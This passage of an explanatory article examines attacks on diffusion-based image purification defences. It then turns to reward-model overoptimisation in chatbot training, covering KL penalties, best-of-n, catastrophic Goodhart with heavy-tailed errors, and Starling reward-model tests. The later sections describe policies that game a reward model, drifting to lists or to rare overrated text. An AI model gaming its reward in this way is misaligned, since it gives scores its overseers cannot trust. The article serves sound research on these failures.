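| Kassis and colleagues: majority vote of ten purifications | 39.45% |
| Liu and Wei: same noise in attack and test | 23.7% |
| Kassis and colleagues: all ten purifications must succeed | 17.19% |

The lowest figure is less damaging than it looks, because if each random purification run failed independently 16% of the time, at least one of ten runs would fail for about 83% of images. The majority vote is more informative, and it shows that the attack worked on at least half of the runs for most images.

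Liu and Wei's figure isolates what the denoising contributes apart from the randomness. It does not predict how a deployed system would do, because a real attacker could not know the noise in advance. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) used a similar test and concluded that these systems cannot purify perturbations. That conclusion is slightly too strong, since an undefended network scores close to zero under the same attack.

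Kassis and colleagues also tried an attack that made smooth changes over many pixels, using a neural network to limit how different the image would look to people. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to about 3% even with majority voting, and on ImageNet it fell to zero. The attack could also have exploited errors in the network that measured visual difference, although earlier work had found the limit strict enough to keep changes hard to see.

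More recent tests have not restored the original claim. In a small experiment on 64 images, *Keep It Real* (2025) reduced a diffusion purifier's worst-case accuracy to 14.1%. *TARO* (Wesego and Rooshenas, 2026) reports better robustness from a newer kind of purifier, which adjusts the image directly until a diffusion model scores it as realistic. It also reports that attacks with badly computed gradients can make such purifiers look far more robust than they are. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) similarly warns that AutoAttack, the standard set of attacks that Nie and colleagues had used, can overstate robustness.

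### What purification does to a perturbation

Kassis and colleagues argue that these attacks mainly target the diffusion model, steering it towards images that the classifier gets wrong. If so, the low accuracies show that a learned measure of realism is imperfect and reveal little about the classifier. Their theorem shows that the attack changes the purifier's output, but it does not establish whether the resulting images are unrealistic. A failed purification could produce an unrealistic image, a realistic image of the wrong class, or a realistic image of the right class that the classifier mislabels. All three lower the measured accuracy, but only the third would be evidence against the off-manifold account.

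One of Liu and Wei's experiments supports Kassis and colleagues. Accuracy was 23.7% when an attack was tested with the same random noise it was built for, and 77.4% when it was tested with different noise. The classifier was the same in both tests, so if the attacks had mainly added a cue that the classifier responds to, more of them should have still worked when the noise changed.

Purification does not work by restoring the original image. Liu and Wei found that it moved attacked images farther from the clean image, increasing the average L2 distance from 1.08 to 3.64. Wang and colleagues also found that purifiers more often smooth or redirect a perturbation than reverse it.

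The purifier helps by compressing the differences between images. With the noise held fixed, two slightly different images come out much more alike than they went in. A typical small perturbation shrank to 23% of its length, so an attack of 8/255 had about the effect of a 1.8/255 attack on the classifier alone. Liu and Wei used this figure and the classifier's tolerance for perturbations to predict an accuracy of 26.0%, close to the measured 23.7%. For two other denoising methods, they predicted 40.9% and 10.6%, and measured 34.9% and 10.9%.

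The compression is uneven. If the data form a single Gaussian cloud, each denoising step multiplies a perturbation along a direction with variance σ² by

1 − h/σ²

where h is the step size. With h = 0.01, ten steps leave 90% of a perturbation along a direction with variance 1, but only 0.1% of one along a direction with variance 0.02. Liu and Wei found a similar pattern in real diffusion models. Changes in directions where images hardly vary, which they call off-manifold, shrink a lot, while changes along the manifold mostly survive.

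This is good evidence that off-manifold changes matter. The predictions assume that the attack shrinks about as much as a random perturbation does. An attacker who could fool the classifier with small changes along the manifold would avoid most of that shrinkage and do much better than predicted. Measured accuracy was only slightly below the prediction in two cases and slightly above it in the third, so errors along the manifold are probably uncommon within 8/255 of a photograph.

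But a direction in which images hardly vary can still carry information about the class, as x₂ does in World A of the two-number example. If a purifier shrinks x₂ to a fifth of its value and leaves x₁ unchanged, accuracy under the usual attack rises from 9% to 57%, while clean accuracy falls from 98.7% to 95.3%. The purifier helps by weakening a pattern that predicts the label, so a gain from purification does not show that the perturbations were meaningless.

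### Penalizing unusual answers

When developers train a chatbot against a reward model, they usually add a penalty for moving away from the original policy π₀. The new policy π maximizes

average score − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The original policy serves as the measure of realism, because the penalty grows when the new policy favours answers that the original would rarely have written. The best policy under this objective gives each answer a probability proportional to

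π₀(a) · e^(r(a)/β)

where r(a) is its score. The table shows what this does to answers that the judge overrates, with β = 0.5 and every other answer scoring 0.

| Overrated answer | Original probability | Overrated by | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A list | 10% | 1 point | 45% |
| Garbled text | one in a million | 1 point | seven in a million |
| Garbled text | one in a million | 10 points | 99.8% |

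A rare answer with original probability p comes to dominate when the judge overrates it by more than about β · log(1/p), which is 6.9 points for the garbled text. The penalty works well against moderate errors on strange answers, the kind the off-manifold account predicts, but does little about equally large errors on common answers, the kind the features account predicts. Eisenstein and colleagues' policies drifted towards common habits, including lists and longer summaries.

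Best-of-n selection also limits unusual answers because it cannot make any answer more than n times as probable as it was under the original model. With n = 100, a one-in-a-million answer has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of being selected. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that the usual formula for the divergence from that model, log n − (n − 1)/n, is an upper bound. For n = 100, the bound is 3.6 nats (the unit of divergence when using natural logarithms). The true value can be much lower, and is zero if the model always writes the same answer.

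Reinforcement learning has no such cap, because KL divergence is an average over all answers and a large change to a rare answer can cost very little. Raising an answer's probability from one in a million to 1% costs

0.01 · log(0.01 / 0.000001) + 0.99 · log(0.99 / 0.999999) ≈ 0.092 − 0.010 = 0.082 nats

If the judge overrates that answer by 1,000 points, the average score rises by about 10, while 99% of the answers are as good as before. If scores were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, a divergence of 0.082 nats could raise the average by only 0.4. Best-of-100 may have 44 times as much divergence, but the overrated answer would add at most 0.1 to its average score.

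### When errors have heavy tails

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved a general version of this result. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows. If the scores of the original policy's answers are heavy-tailed and have a finite average, then for any M and any ε above zero, some policy has an average score above M and a divergence from the original policy below ε.

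The proof gives answers that score above t a total probability of c/t, which raises the average by about c or more. If P(t) is the original probability of scoring above t, this costs about

(c/t) · log( (c/t) / P(t) )

Suppose c = 10 and P(t) = 1/t³, which is a heavy tail. The divergence is about 0.16 nats at t = 1,000 and 0.0003 nats at t = 1,000,000, and it approaches zero as t grows. If P(t) = e^(−t), the divergence is about 10 nats at both values, and choosing more extreme answers does not reduce it.

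A policy with almost no divergence gives almost the same answers as before, so if true quality is not also heavy-tailed, average quality hardly changes, however high the score. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. They also prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and there is no limit on how good an answer can be, relaxing the penalty raises average quality without limit.

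The theorem shows that a bad policy like this exists, but not that training will find it. A training run that never samples the overrated answer cannot learn to repeat it. The problem also disappears if scores are bounded. With a grader that marks from 1 to 10, producing one overrated answer 1% of the time adds at most 0.09 to the average score.

The theorem does not depend on why the judge overrates an answer, so it supports neither account. It does show a weakness of average divergence as a measure of realism, because a policy can stay close to the original on average and still sometimes produce answers the original would almost never write.

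### One reward model on ordinary and strange text

To see whether real reward models have heavy tails, Kwa and colleagues tested the reward model Starling 7B-alpha on several kinds of text. Its scores for 16,000 passages written by a chatbot were roughly normally distributed, which means light tails. The results for 30,000 sequences of random tokens (the word pieces that language models read) were ambiguous.

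They also searched directly for token sequences that the model scored highly. The best one scored about 1.9 points above the chatbot's average, but the chatbot had only about a one in 10⁵⁸² chance of writing it. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would diverge from the chatbot by 13.35 nats and raise its average score by only about 0.02 points. With β = 0.5, the judge would have to overrate this sequence by about 670 points before it was worth producing. The penalty is therefore easily strong enough to stop the policy from producing the strange text this search found, though a better search might find text with a much higher score.

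Light-tailed errors that are independent of quality would not explain why quality peaked and then fell in Gao and colleagues' experiments. Kwa and colleagues think the likely reason is that errors and quality are related, because the answers a reward model overrates most may have features that people dislike.

An example adapted from theirs shows how much this matters. Suppose quality is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The judge scores answers perfectly if their quality is below −1 or above 1, but makes random errors with a standard deviation of 2 on answers in between. The errors have light tails and average zero at every level of quality. But almost all of the very highest scores go to mediocre answers with large positive errors, so selecting for ever higher scores never raises average quality much above 1, even though much better answers exist.

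This explanation fits the features account better than the off-manifold one, because the errors can occur without strange answers. Kwa and colleagues did not test the explanation, and they mention that Gao and colleagues' reward models might simply have had heavier tails than the ones they examined.
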